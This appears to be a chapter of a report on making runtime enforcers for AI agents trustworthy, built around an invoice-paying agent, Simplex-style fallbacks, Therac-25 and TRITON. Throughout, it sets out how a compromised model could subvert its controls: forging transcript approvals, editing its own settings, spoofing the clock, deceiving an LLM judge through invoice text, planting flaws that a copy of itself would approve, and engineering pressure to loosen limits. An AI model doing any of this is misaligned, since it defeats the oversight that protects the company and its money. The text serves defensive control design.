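Other proof assistants have had bugs too. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* mentions some in Isabelle, which was used for most of seL4's proofs. seL4's developers consider it very unlikely that a prover bug affects their result, and advise anyone worried about the proof to worry about its other assumptions first. That is good advice for a proof written in good faith, since its authors would only hit a bug by accident, but it is less reassuring when the author is a compromised model that might search for a bug in the checker.

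Using two independent checkers makes a false proof harder to construct, because it must exploit a bug in each. Kumar's example shows that a proof can do this. The company should run the checkers on a machine that the model cannot access, and run them again when their developers release fixes.

A correct checker will still accept a proof of a useless theorem. One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. A program that left the data unchanged in both steps would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. The number of theorems is therefore a poor measure of how much has been established, especially if the same AI wrote both the program and the theorems. Lean-zip also passed a conventional test suite, which is separate evidence that it does its job.

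### How mutation tests expose a weak specification

A mutation test deliberately introduces a mistake into a program and runs the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification may be missing something. For the invoice agent, suppose the enforcer keeps its total in a variable S, and the specification requires that

S ≤ 50,000 after every step.

A tester deletes the line that adds each payment to S. The variable now stays at zero all day, so the condition always holds and the verifier accepts the program. But the agent can make six payments of €10,000, or 60, without reaching the limit. The specification was about the enforcer's own variable when it should have been about the money. A better version is

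the sum of all payments sent to the bank today ≤ 50,000.

With this specification, the verifier rejects the altered program. The tester might next raise the limit on each payment from €10,000 to €20,000. The verifier would accept this change, because the daily total still cannot exceed €50,000. The company would then know that it needs a separate condition limiting the size of each payment.

Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that makes such changes automatically. It alters conditions, stops the program from updating its data, or removes whole statements. In IronFleet, it rediscovered the missing requirement about repeated requests, but needed an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on which function it altered. The verifier accepted some changes only if they matched in two parts of the program.

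A person has to judge each change that the verifier accepts, because some are harmless. For example, removing a line that formats the log should not invalidate a proof about payments. Mutation tests also cannot reveal a requirement missing from both the program and the specification. If nobody thought about duplicate invoices, the program has no check for them that a mutation could remove.

Testers can look for missing requirements by trying to prove that a specification allows something undesirable. Fonseca and colleagues combined IronFleet's specification with that of a simple counter and proved that a single request could move the counter to any value. For the invoice enforcer, someone could try to prove that the specification allows two payments for one invoice. If the proof succeeds, the company has to add a rule. Moon and Varshney's experience with a condition about an empty list is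 a reason to test each condition separately.

### Evidence to ask for at each gap

For the step from intention to specification, an assessor should ask for a plain-language version of every rule and have someone from the accounts department who did not write the specification compare it with what the company wants. The assessor should also ask for the results of the mutation tests, with a reason for each accepted change, and for proofs of a few consequences the company expects, such as "no invoice is paid twice".

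To check the step from specification to source code, the assessor should run the verifier on the exact version in use. A simple test of the tools is to add a false statement to the same build and check that they reject it, since IronFleet's faulty build tool could have accepted one. The developers should list every axiom and all code that the proof leaves out. For the invoice enforcer, the unproved code probably includes the parts that read requests, store the daily total and communicate with the bank. The assessor can test these with repeated messages, unexpected line breaks, failed writes to disk and sudden restarts. A very thorough search is practical because, in the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied, the code, scripts and specifications at the boundary of the proof typically came to only a few hundred lines.

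The best evidence that the enforcer was compiled correctly is a proof that the compiled program matches the source, which seL4 has in some configurations. Without such a proof, the developers can compile the enforcer with two unrelated compilers and compare the two versions' decisions on millions of requests, including amounts just below and above each limit. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for a test program, which is encouraging, but it could still happen. The company also needs a record that links the program in service to the source code that the verifier checked.

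The assessor should ask for a list of hardware assumptions as specific as seL4's and compare it with the actual machine. The list should identify the processor, the kernel configuration and every device that can write directly to memory. Error-correcting memory makes it less likely that a fault will change the daily total. If the invariant concerns secrecy, the company also needs to measure timing channels, because seL4's proofs do not cover them.

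## Can the model influence the enforcer?

A proof about the invoice agent's enforcer is of little use if the agent helped build the enforcer or can change it afterwards. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be tamper-proof therefore applies from the enforcer's first line of code to its latest update. Two radiation machines that had the same software fault show the value of keeping a safety check separate.

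### The Therac-25 and the Therac-20

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes how the machine was designed and what went wrong.

At a clinic in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-rays when the patient needed electrons, then changed it to "e". Because she corrected it quickly, one part of the program set up the machine for the old entry and another part for the new one. The software apparently had no check for such a mismatch. The patient should have received 180 rads, but later simulations indicated that he received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months later, and a second patient at the clinic died after the same sequence of events.

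The older Therac-20 had the same fault. Leveson and Turner report that one Therac-20, at a training centre in Chicago, sometimes blew fuses three times a week when a new class of students started. After the Tyler accidents, the centre's physicist found that the students' unusual ways of editing the settings triggered the bug. The bug had never endangered a patient, because independent circuits monitored the beam and kept it from turning on.

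The Therac-20's designers added a computer to a machine that could already work without one, and they kept its hardware protection. The manufacturer, AECL, designed the Therac-25 around the computer and chose not to duplicate all of that hardware, so the software had to do much of its own checking. In its safety analysis, AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion. It did not justify the figure and apparently did not consider software errors.

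Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, writes that engineers still often replace hardware backups with software. Where they keep the hardware, software often controls it, so a fault in the software may disable the backup too.

### An attack on safety controllers

The Therac-25's software failed by accident, but an adversary may attack the protective system deliberately. In 2017, hackers installed malware on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers are computers that shut down a process when conditions become dangerous. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) explains that the hackers entered through the plant's other networks and then moved to the safety system.

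According to an indictment summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the hackers wanted the safety system to stop working while the plant appeared to run normally. Bugs in the malware prevented this. Several controllers detected an anomaly and shut the plant down, which led investigators to the malware. *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), a US defence analysis, adds that the shutdown began when a check of the controller's code failed. The self-checks clearly helped, but a plant cannot rely on its attackers making mistakes.

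The controllers also had a physical key switch. According to a security advisory in the vulnerability database GCVE, the malware worked only if the switch was in the "program" position. Turning the key out of that position would have blocked this attack, but staff had to remember to do it. The FBI recommends that operators' screens display an alarm whenever the switch is in the "program" position.

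An AI agent might also reach the systems that are supposed to confine it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

### Where the model can take part

The proof that the daily total never exceeds €50,000 assumes that the enforcer applies the same test at every step. Let cᵢ be the code and policy in force when the agent proposes action aᵢ. The induction needs

cᵢ₊₁ = cᵢ, whatever aᵢ is.

If some action lets the agent raise the limit to €500,000, the proof no longer applies to the next step. Other changes are harder to notice. If the agent can add payees, every payment will still go to a listed payee and the bank's statement will still match the enforcer's log, but the rule about payees will no longer protect the company.

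Legitimate changes to the policy must therefore come from outside the agent's control. The starting version, c₁, needs the same protection, because the agent could benefit from a flaw that the model wrote into it months earlier.

| Stage | How the model might take part | How the company could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the code | Programmers use the same model as a coding assistant | People write or fully review the enforcer |
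| Setting the policy | The model drafts rules that staff accept unread | Accounts staff write the rules and sign them |
| Holding credentials | The agent can read the enforcer's files or memory | Keep the credentials on a separate machine |
| Keeping records and time | The agent can edit the day's total or set the date | Only the enforcer writes the total, and the agent cannot set its clock |
| Approving exceptions | The agent writes the explanation that the approver reads | The approver checks the request against another source |
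| Installing updates | A maintenance agent runs the same model | A person installs each update after an independent review |

The company has to consider every copy of the model, including those that do other jobs. How far a compromise spreads depends on its cause. Instructions hidden in a bill affect only the sessions that read the bill or something derived from it, so a copy that reviews code elsewhere may be unaffected. A backdoor or an unintended aim is in the weights, which all the copies share. If the company's assurance argument allows for altered weights, the company must assume that the coding assistant and the maintenance agent are compromised too.

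Ordinary coding agents can already access many of the files that control them. When Li and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI in their most permissive modes, all three could write to their own settings files, though the experiments did not show whether the new settings would take effect. Claude Code and Codex CLI could also rewrite their transcripts, which record what happened in a session. When a session resumed, all three products loaded a forged transcript entry as if the user had written it. An enforcer that searched the transcript for a manager's approval could therefore find an approval that the agent had forged.

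Li and colleagues also gave agents false times. A wrong date in a note changed no action in 30 runs because the agents checked the system clock, but they accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs. If the invoice enforcer took the date from the agent or its tools, the agent could reset the €50,000 daily limit by changing the date.

### A second model as the judge

Some products ask a second language model to judge whether an action should go ahead. Unlike a fixed rule, this judge can consider, for example, what an email means. Li and colleagues tested the judges in Claude Code and Codex CLI by simulating five kinds of failure, such as empty replies and dropped connections. Both products retried for one to three minutes, then blocked the action every time. Codex CLI's judge approved all 30 harmless actions it received, and Claude Code's approved 14 of 15.

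The two judges are less independent of the agent than their performance suggests. Both read the text of the proposed action, which the agent writes. Codex CLI's judge also receives the agent's justification and the output of its tools, so a fraudster could put one message for the agent and another for the judge in the same invoice. Codex CLI stores the verdict in a file that the agent can change. Li and colleagues did not test how hard it would be to trick either judge into approving something harmful.

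The company could give the judge only the payee and the amount, but the judge could then do little that an ordinary rule cannot. A judge is useful because it can read free text, and the agent can influence the judge through that text.

A better solution is to let the judge refuse actions but never override the rules:

permit a ⟺ the rules allow a **and** the judge approves a.

A payment must both satisfy the rules and get the judge's approval, so even if the agent deceives the judge, the rules still keep payments below €50,000 a day. If either check were enough, the agent could exceed the limit by persuading the judge.

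Errico proposes some flexibility of this second kind. In his specification, an enforcer can block an action by default but allow it when the context shows that the user wants it. For example, it can let the agent delete records after the user has asked the agent to clean up test data. This is convenient for low-risk actions, but it would be a mistake for the payment limit, because the agent can influence or even forge the context.

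### A person who approves requests

A person who approves a system's actions can also end up relying on the system they are supposed to check, even though human approval seems more independent. At Tyler, the Therac-25 stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the clinic's manuals did not explain. According to Leveson and Turner, the display put the dose at 6 of the 202 units requested. The machine often stopped, which until then had only been an inconvenience, so the operator pressed "P" to proceed. The patient, who was already trying to get up, felt another shock.

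The operator could not see or hear the patient, because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Her only information came from the machine, and it was wrong. Leveson concludes that relying on operators to catch errors is unrealistic, particularly if they have no means of detecting them. She recommends making safe states easy to reach and dangerous ones hard to reach, whereas the Therac-25 let the operator resume treatment with a single key.

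Someone who approves an agent's requests is in a similar position if the agent also explains them. The number of requests makes this worse. Errico notes that agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute, and that overloaded reviewers start to approve requests automatically. At 200 calls a minute and ten seconds per review, a person would need about 33 minutes to check one minute of the agent's work.

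Even an attentive manager will eventually approve a harmful request if the agent can keep asking. The enforcer should therefore limit the number of approval requests, a rule that accounted for most of the benefit in Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation. It should also limit how much money one approval can release, since the manager may wrongly approve even the first request.

The company can also require more than a click for each approval. Leveson and Turner criticise the Therac-25's designers for no longer requiring operators to re-enter a prescription after a mistake, which made the machine easier to use but less safe. For an unusual payment, the enforcer could have the manager type the account number from the signed contract and refuse the payment if it differs from the agent's request. The manager would then provide information that did not come from the agent.

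### Code written by the model it constrains

A model can influence an enforcer most thoroughly by writing its code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic's leadership estimates the share at over 90% when scripts and experimental code are included.

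InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude wrote roughly 90% of the code in Claude Code. It also reports the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. Claude Code includes some of the checks that restrict what Claude can do on a user's computer. The 90% figure doesn't show how much of the code for those checks Claude wrote, so a company that relies on them should ask.

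Claude also reviews code. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic uses an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed changes. According to The Decoder, a retrospective analysis of earlier incidents on claude.ai found that roughly one in three of the underlying bugs would not have got past this reviewer. But the analysis covered ordinary bugs, and a compromised model might plant a flaw designed to get past another copy of itself.

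Suppose a reviewer misses two-thirds of the flaws in some code. If a second reviewer has the same miss rate but makes independent mistakes, the two together miss 4/9, or 44%. If the second has exactly the same blind spots, they still miss 67%. If both are copies of a model with a backdoor, the second might deliberately approve flaws the first planted. Repeating the review does not solve this problem. InfoQ describes one change to Claude Code that went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, but the number of rounds is little evidence of how independent they were.

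Better average code quality does not rule out a deliberate flaw in the enforcer. The Decoder quotes Anthropic's assessment that Claude's code was somewhat worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by June 2026. A program of that quality can still contain one such flaw in the line that compares a payment with the limit.

To restore independence, the company needs a review that the model cannot influence. This would be impractical for an entire modern codebase, but an enforcer can be small. At 50 lines an hour, a careful reviewer could read a 500-line enforcer in ten hours, and the company could easily afford two reviewers. They should work from the accounts department's written rules instead of the model's comments or summary, because a false explanation could hide a flaw. Someone who has not seen the code should write the tests.

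A proof can reduce how much the reviewers have to read. It matters much less who wrote the proof or the code it covers, as long as people write the specification and two independent tools check the proof. Reviewers still have to read the parts of the enforcer outside the proof line by line. A model from another developer could provide an additional review, though it may have learned some of the same mistakes from similar training data.

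### Protecting the policy and its updates

After the review, the company must ensure that the enforcer runs only what people approved. For the policy, it can use digital signatures. The finance director signs each version with a private key on a device that the agent cannot access, and the enforcer rejects any policy without a valid signature. Each version should also have a number, and the enforcer should reject any version with a lower number than the current one. Otherwise, the agent could restore an old policy with a higher limit, since its signature would still be valid.

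A signature proves that someone approved a file, but not that they understood it. If the model drafts a 40-page policy and the director signs it unread, the model has effectively set the policy. The signing software should therefore list each change separately, such as "daily limit: €50,000 → €80,000", and the company should check that software as carefully as it checks the enforcer.

The enforcer's program can run from storage that its machine cannot write to, with a physical switch to allow updates. This does not protect the copy in memory. CISA's *HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis of the malware used against the petrochemical plant, reports that the malware modified the safety controllers' programs in memory. The company should also keep the agent off the enforcer's machine and regularly restart the enforcer from the protected copy, while preserving the day's total.

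The FBI advises plants to keep safety systems on isolated networks in locked cabinets and to use one-way connections for outgoing data. An invoice enforcer cannot be completely isolated because it has to receive requests, but its connection to the agent can be limited to payment requests, so that no message from the agent can change the program or the policy. The emergency stop should also be separate from the agent, because Claude Code's own tool for stopping background tasks reported success while a process kept running.

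The company's own staff can let in an attack by installing an update. The Department of Justice describes another campaign, in which hackers allegedly hid malware in genuine updates from industrial software suppliers, which customers then downloaded. A supplier's signature would not prevent this if the hackers altered the update before the supplier signed it. A small enforcer with a fixed job should rarely need updates, so people can compare each new version with the old one and repeat the verification before installing it.

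### Evidence that an enforcer is independent

An assessor can check whether an enforcer is independent by drawing a diagram like the one for complete mediation and tracing the arrows backwards. The assessor identifies who or what can change the enforcer's code, policy, credentials, records and clock, and then who or what can influence those people and programs. The diagram should include advice, such as a policy drafted by the model or a summary that a manager reads before approving a change. Every path that leads back to the model should pass through either the payment-request interface or a review that does not depend on the model.

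The assessor should then test the diagram with a script, as for complete mediation. This time the script should use the agent's permissions to try to edit the policy, read the credentials, change the clock, forge an approval and install an update. The company should also be able to show who wrote, reviewed and installed each change to the live enforcer.

Reviewers need testing as well. The company could plant 20 different flaws in copies of the enforcer and ask the reviewers to find them. If they find all 20, the company can be 95% confident that their detection rate is at least 86%, by the same calculation as for failure-free tests. The result applies only to flaws similar to the planted ones, so some of those should be hard to notice. The company can also test approvers by occasionally sending them false requests that cannot release any money.

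A supplier's own assurance is weak evidence. In September 1985, after an earlier accident, AECL modified the Therac-25 at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, and claimed that this improved its safety by at least five orders of magnitude. Leveson and Turner report that when the hospital later asked about a patient's burns, AECL replied that the machine could not have caused them. The staff accepted this, partly because of the earlier claim. A year later, a second overdose led them to conclude that the machine had injured the first patient too.

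Leveson and Turner cite a proposal for a panel independent of the manufacturer to analyse the safety of each new type of machine before hospitals use it, because few hospitals had the time or resources to do this themselves. Most companies that buy AI agents are in the same position. An outside assessor could examine a widely used enforcer once for many customers, but each customer would still have to check its own policy, credentials and update process.

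Leveson would not accept an estimated probability as evidence about software. She prefers the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which allows only evidence that people can verify, such as measurements and test results. Littlewood and Rushby use probabilities, but in their bound a model that helped to write both the agent's tools and the enforcer would count as a common cause of failure. Under either approach, the company needs a record of what the model contributed to before it can claim that the enforcer is independent.

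## Is refusing an action enough, and what does it cost?

The argument for relying on an enforcer holds only if a refusal leaves the system in a safe state. When the invoice agent's enforcer refuses a payment, the money stays in the account and someone can review the invoice later. But if an enforcer refuses a steering command in a moving car, the car keeps moving. Even where doing nothing is safe, refusals can prevent useful work.

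### When doing nothing keeps the rule true

An enforcer can block only the agent's actions. Meanwhile clerks edit records, the bank charges fees and time passes. Alglave and Cousot give conditions under which a property I of the whole system holds throughout a run:

1. I is true at the start.
2. Every action that the enforcer permits keeps I true.
3. Every step that the enforcer does not control also keeps I true.

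By induction, the invariant I is then true after every step. The daily payment limit meets the third condition because only payments through the enforcer can raise the day's total.

A slightly different rule, that the company's bank balance must never fall below €5,000, fails the condition. A €300 bank fee would take a balance of €5,200 down to €4,900 even if the enforcer refused every payment that day. The company could have the enforcer refuse any payment that would take the balance below €6,000, but this works only if fees and other automatic charges total no more than €1,000 before somebody adds money.

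Alglave and Cousot therefore distinguish rules about the agent's actions from rules about the state of the world. Only the agent can break a rule about its actions, so the enforcer always has a chance to prevent the violation. Other events can break a rule about the state of the world even while the agent does nothing.

Refusal can also be unsafe when it interrupts a job with several steps. Suppose the company asks the invoice agent to switch insurers. The agent cancels the old contract, and the enforcer then refuses the first payment to the new insurer because the day's payments have reached €50,000. Each decision followed the rules, but the company now has no insurance. The enforcer could prevent this by allowing the cancellation only after the new cover has started. A compromised model might also use up the limit on invoices that could have waited, so that an urgent payment fails. The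 company could reserve part of the limit for urgent payments.

### A car that has to stop

Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and its brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second. The distance it needs to stop is

v² / 2b = 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres,

where v is the speed and b is the braking rate. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car covers another 10 metres first, so it needs 50 metres in total.

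The property "the car has not hit anything" fails the third condition, because the car can hit an obstacle without any new command. Engineers need a stricter property that leaves room to recover:

d ≥ vτ + v² / 2b,

where d is the distance to the obstacle and τ is the delay. While this holds, braking will prevent a collision. The enforcer must therefore refuse any command that would make it false, and must start braking before the car's own motion does so.

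A monitor that acts at 45 metres is too late. The car has 35 metres left when the brakes respond, but it needs 40 to stop. It hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 5 × 35) ≈ 7 m/s, or about 25 km/h. A designer who forgot the delay would expect the car to stop with 5 metres to spare.

Even 50 metres is too late if the monitor checks the car only ten times a second and the controller is compromised. Just after a check, the controller could accelerate at 3 m/s². By the next check, the car would have travelled about 2 metres and reached 20.3 m/s, at which speed it needs about 51.4 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore intervene at about 53.4 metres. Wu and colleagues similarly note that, for high-risk actions in general, a decision justified at one stage may no longer be valid when the system acts on it.

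The calculation also depends on the road. If rain halves the braking rate, the car needs 90 metres to stop instead of 50. Enforcing the payment limit required no model of the world, but here the enforcer must have a small one, a reliable lower limit on how well the car can brake.

### Simplex and runtime assurance

In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha published a general design for systems of this kind in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation for a committee that Sha chaired, describes the design, called Simplex, as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another. The lecture slides *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which draw on Sha's own, show its three parts:

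- A complex subsystem performs well but is less reliable.
- A simple fallback subsystem performs less well but is highly reliable.
- A safety check decides which subsystem's output to use.

For example, a new and complicated program might sort a list while a simple checker confirms that the result is in order and contains exactly the original items. If the check fails, the system sorts the original list with a method that has been proved correct. The answer is right even if the new program is malicious, provided that it cannot alter the original list or prevent the switch. However, the fallback can be very slow. With a million items, a basic method such as bubble sort may need about 500 billion comparisons, while a good one needs about 20 million.

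The sorting system can switch to its fallback after a wrong answer because it still has the original list. A car cannot undo a collision, so its safety check must test whether the fallback could still recover after the next command, and switch to the fallback before that command runs if it could not.

In aviation, engineers call this approach runtime assurance. Wu and colleagues describe it as placing an assured decision component between an untrusted controller and the system the component protects. For example, an experimental autopilot might fly a drone while a monitor tracks its height and course. If the drone comes too close to the ground, a simpler and better-tested autopilot takes over. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying and eventually land it.

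The argument for a system that switches to a fallback must establish more than the argument for an enforcer that only refuses actions. The monitor must never switch too late, the fallback must work from every situation in which the monitor might switch, and the untrusted controller must be unable to interfere with either. The trusted base therefore includes the fallback, as well as any sensors and physical assumptions the monitor relies on.

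### A learned guard for AI agents

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, applied this idea to agents built on language models. They define a situation as safe if some way of acting from then on would avoid failure for good. Let ℓ(s) be the distance from failure in situation s. They assign each situation the value

V = max over policies of ( min over time of ℓ(s) ),

where a policy here means a way of choosing actions. V is the closest the system ever comes to failure if it acts as safely as possible, and a situation is safe when V is at least zero. For the car above, with its half-second delay, V at 20 m/s is d − 50. It is 10 when the obstacle is 60 metres away and −5 at 45 metres.

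Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate this value and choose recovery actions. The model learned by trial and error from simulated consequences, such as collisions.

In the main test, a car moves at constant speed among obstacles. The guard receives a written description of the scene and can steer but not brake. Pandya and colleagues first let each guard drive throughout:

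| Guard | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard with exact data about the scene | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two GPT models were not trained for this task, and OpenAI has since released much stronger ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

ReGuard then supervised three other language models and took over only when it predicted a failure. All three reached the goal more often with ReGuard than with any of the alternatives. One alternative, a monitor based on the existing safety classifier LlamaGuard, could only stop the agent. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused. Pandya and colleagues point out that a real car would keep moving after the refusal. The monitor's success rate was no higher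 than that of the unguarded models.

Giving this monitor a recovery policy did not help much. One of the policies tested reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove throughout. But the monitor, like the one that brakes at 45 metres, acted too late. It had learned to predict only whether the next action would cause a collision, so it often switched to the recovery policy when no steering could prevent one.

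These results support training the monitor and the fallback together, but ReGuard does not enforce an invariant. It failed in almost a fifth of the runs it drove. The monitor detected only 56% of the proposed actions from which the fallback could not have recovered, and a compromised agent could search for the ones it misses. Since ReGuard is itself a neural network, it would also be hard to inspect. Engineers can prove that a simple braking rule works under stated physical assumptions, but steering among unpredictable obstacles is much harder to analyse.

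The fallback may also depend on a person. In another simulation, Pandya and colleagues told ReGuard the correct manoeuvre, and ReGuard then advised a driver played by a second language model. Its advice reduced the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver who listened only to advice that seemed urgent, the rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%.

In a third test, the guard could remove up to five items before checkout from shopping carts that exceeded a $50 budget. ReGuard met the budget in seven of eight cases, as did GPT-4o. For a real shopping agent, an ordinary enforcer could meet the budget every time by refusing to check out any cart over $50. The customer might then end up with nothing, so a learned guard could still be useful for choosing what to remove. But where refusal is safe, the company should rely on the fixed rule to guarantee that the budget is met.

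### The Warsaw landing accident

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. An earlier flight had reported wind shear, a sudden change in wind, so the pilots approached faster than usual, as their manual instructed. The right wheels touched down first, 770 metres from the start of the runway, and the left wheels followed nine seconds later.

The aircraft had an interlock to keep two of its braking devices, reverse thrust and the ground spoilers, from operating in flight. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift. Reverse thrust required weight on both main legs of the landing gear. The spoilers required either that or fast-turning wheels on both legs. With only the right leg compressed, the interlock blocked both devices, and the pilots could not override it. *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* puts the resulting delay at about nine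 seconds.

The wheel brakes, which had separate logic, began to work about four seconds after the left wheels touched down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 133 km/h and hit an earth bank. A pilot and a passenger died.

The interlock had followed its rule. Withholding reverse thrust is sensible in flight, where using it could be dangerous, but these pilots were on a wet runway and needed it. An enforcer is limited by what it can observe, and the interlock's sensors did not distinguish an aircraft in the air from one rolling on a single landing-gear leg, so neither allowing nor withholding reverse thrust was a safe default.

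A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. At first contact, the aircraft was moving at about 87 m/s with 2,030 metres of runway left. After the left wheels touched down, it slowed at an average of about 1.92 m/s² until it reached the end of the runway. If it had slowed at that rate from first contact, it would have needed about 1,990 metres to stop. That margin of about 40 metres is too small to establish that it would have stayed on the runway.

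Höhl and Ladkin (1997) warn that it is probably wrong to call the braking logic the main cause of the accident, as many commentators did. The official report named the pilots' decisions and behaviour as the probable cause. Höhl and Ladkin add the runway surface and the position of the earth bank, which the report describes but does not list as causes. They argue that the overrun might have been a minor incident if the ground beyond the runway had been clear.

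Designers of enforcers should likewise ask what will limit the damage if a refusal is wrong. For the invoice agent, this could be a staff member who can make urgent payments without the agent. An override might have helped the pilots at Warsaw, but a compromised agent must not be able to use one.

### Separating instructions from data

Where refusal is safe, its main drawback is that it can prevent useful work. An enforcer can sometimes avoid unnecessary refusals if it has information about where each part of a request came from. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems that Aljumaily and colleagues describe, use this kind of information.

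CaMeL derives the steps of a task, and the flow of data between them, from the user's trusted request. It then checks each tool call against rules about what the data may do. Suppose a manager asks the invoice agent to pay the latest bill from a listed printing company. In a system of this kind, a model that has read only the manager's request could write a plan:

1. Find the printer's latest bill.
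2. Read the amount due.
3. Pay that amount to the printer's account on the payee list.

A second model, which has no tools, then reads the bill and returns the amount. The bill might contain a hidden instruction to pay a stranger, but the plan has no step for this and nothing written in the bill can add one.

The bill can still affect the values in the plan. If a fraudster changes the amount from €900 to €9,000, the agent will request €9,000, because it is supposed to take the amount from the bill. The company needs another rule to catch this, such as one that compares the amount with the original order. Some legitimate jobs also don't fit the design. If the manager asks the agent to follow the instructions in an attached checklist, no model can write the full plan without reading the checklist.

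FIDES labels data by integrity, which is how far the system trusts it, and by confidentiality, which determines who may receive it. Under the usual rule for such labels, a value made from several sources takes the lowest integrity and the highest confidentiality among them. If the agent combines a trusted supplier name with an account number from an emailed bill, the result is untrusted, and the enforcer can refuse a payment to that account. If the agent writes a summary from public prices and private salaries, the enforcer can refuse a request to email it to a supplier.

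These labels can spread too widely. An agent might read one suspicious email and then write ten replies, only one of which uses anything from it. If the system can't trace which reply was affected, it has to treat all ten as untrusted.

According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended system. AgentDojo has 97 tasks, so the difference is about seven. With Kairos, the enforcer that confines a whole coding agent, the agent completed slightly more tasks on the same benchmark than it did unprotected. These results suggest that strong enforcement need not make an agent much less useful, but they do not show that Kairos is the better design, because the two tests used different setups.

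### How much work an enforcer prevents

Aljumaily and colleagues' own experiments in 2026 support this, at least for short tasks. They gave their two small models 78 ordinary runs under each defence, with no attacks:

| Defence | Tasks completed, 1.5B model | Tasks completed, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 99% |
| Strictest enforcer | 71% | 99% |
| Strictest enforcer, marked text and a detector | 44% | 100% |

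The strictest enforcer did not reduce the number of tasks the larger model completed, and it helped the smaller model complete more. Without an enforcer, the smaller model took unauthorised actions in 40% of the runs in which nobody was attacking it. Aljumaily and colleagues attribute the improvement to the enforcer blocking such actions. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is wide, from 5 to 35 percentage points.

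These conditions favoured the enforcer because its policy covered all 13 tasks and each task needed only one to three tool calls. Suppose an enforcer has a 1% chance of wrongly refusing each action an agent needs, independently of the others. A task with three actions then has a 97% chance of avoiding any wrongful refusal, but a task with 50 actions has only about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰). Short benchmark tasks may therefore understate how often wrongful refusals disrupt agents that work for hours.

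When the enforcer refuses an action, the agent may still complete the task in another permitted way or pass it to a person. If staff have to handle five of the company's 100 daily invoices at ten minutes each, the enforcer adds 50 minutes to their work each day. The company can compare this with the time the agent saves on the other 95.

Reducing human review can weaken the protection. In Aljumaily and colleagues' simulation, the company could skip human review of most severe actions when the agent had read no untrusted material. With the strictest enforcer, this cut the number of reviews by about a third without increasing harm. With a weaker enforcer, the same change was dangerous if the system that tracked untrusted material failed completely. Severe actions by a compromised model then rose from 1.7% to 7.7% of episodes.

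### Pressure to loosen the policy

Staff who keep meeting refusals may ask for a more permissive policy. Aljumaily and colleagues' experiments can't show how often this happens, because nobody in them could change the rules in response to a refusal. Some indirect evidence suggests that people accept weaker controls for convenience. The Therac-25's designers stopped requiring operators to re-enter a prescription after a mistake, and Errico observes that companies often give agents far more authority than they need. Neither example shows that refusals were the reason. A company can collect better evidence by recording which refusals led to each change in its policy.

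A looser policy could allow much more harm. In the simulation, when the strictest enforcer had all its rules, the average harm from a compromised model was 0.69 out of 10 without human review. When each rule had only a 60% chance of being included, the average rose to 2.17, even with human review of suspicious actions.

Suppose staff permanently raise the invoice agent's daily limit from €50,000 to €80,000 after a busy week. If a fraud goes unnoticed for five days, the maximum loss rises from €250,000 to €400,000. If staff instead approve an extra €30,000 for one day, the maximum loss over those five days is €280,000. Temporary exceptions are much safer, provided that the enforcer ends them automatically.

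A compromised model might also create the pressure deliberately. It could pay the least urgent invoices each morning so that the limit blocks important ones in the afternoon, until staff decide the limit is too low and change the policy file themselves.

Before changing the policy, the company should find out why the enforcer refused a legitimate action. Alglave and Cousot distinguish what a policy allows from what an enforcer can accept on the evidence it has. The company needs a better rule if the policy forbids the action, but better records if the policy allows it and the enforcer lacks evidence. For example, the enforcer might block payment of an invoice because a clerk has not yet recorded the delivery. The company should then have deliveries recorded sooner, because dropping the delivery rule would also let the agent pay for goods that never arrived.
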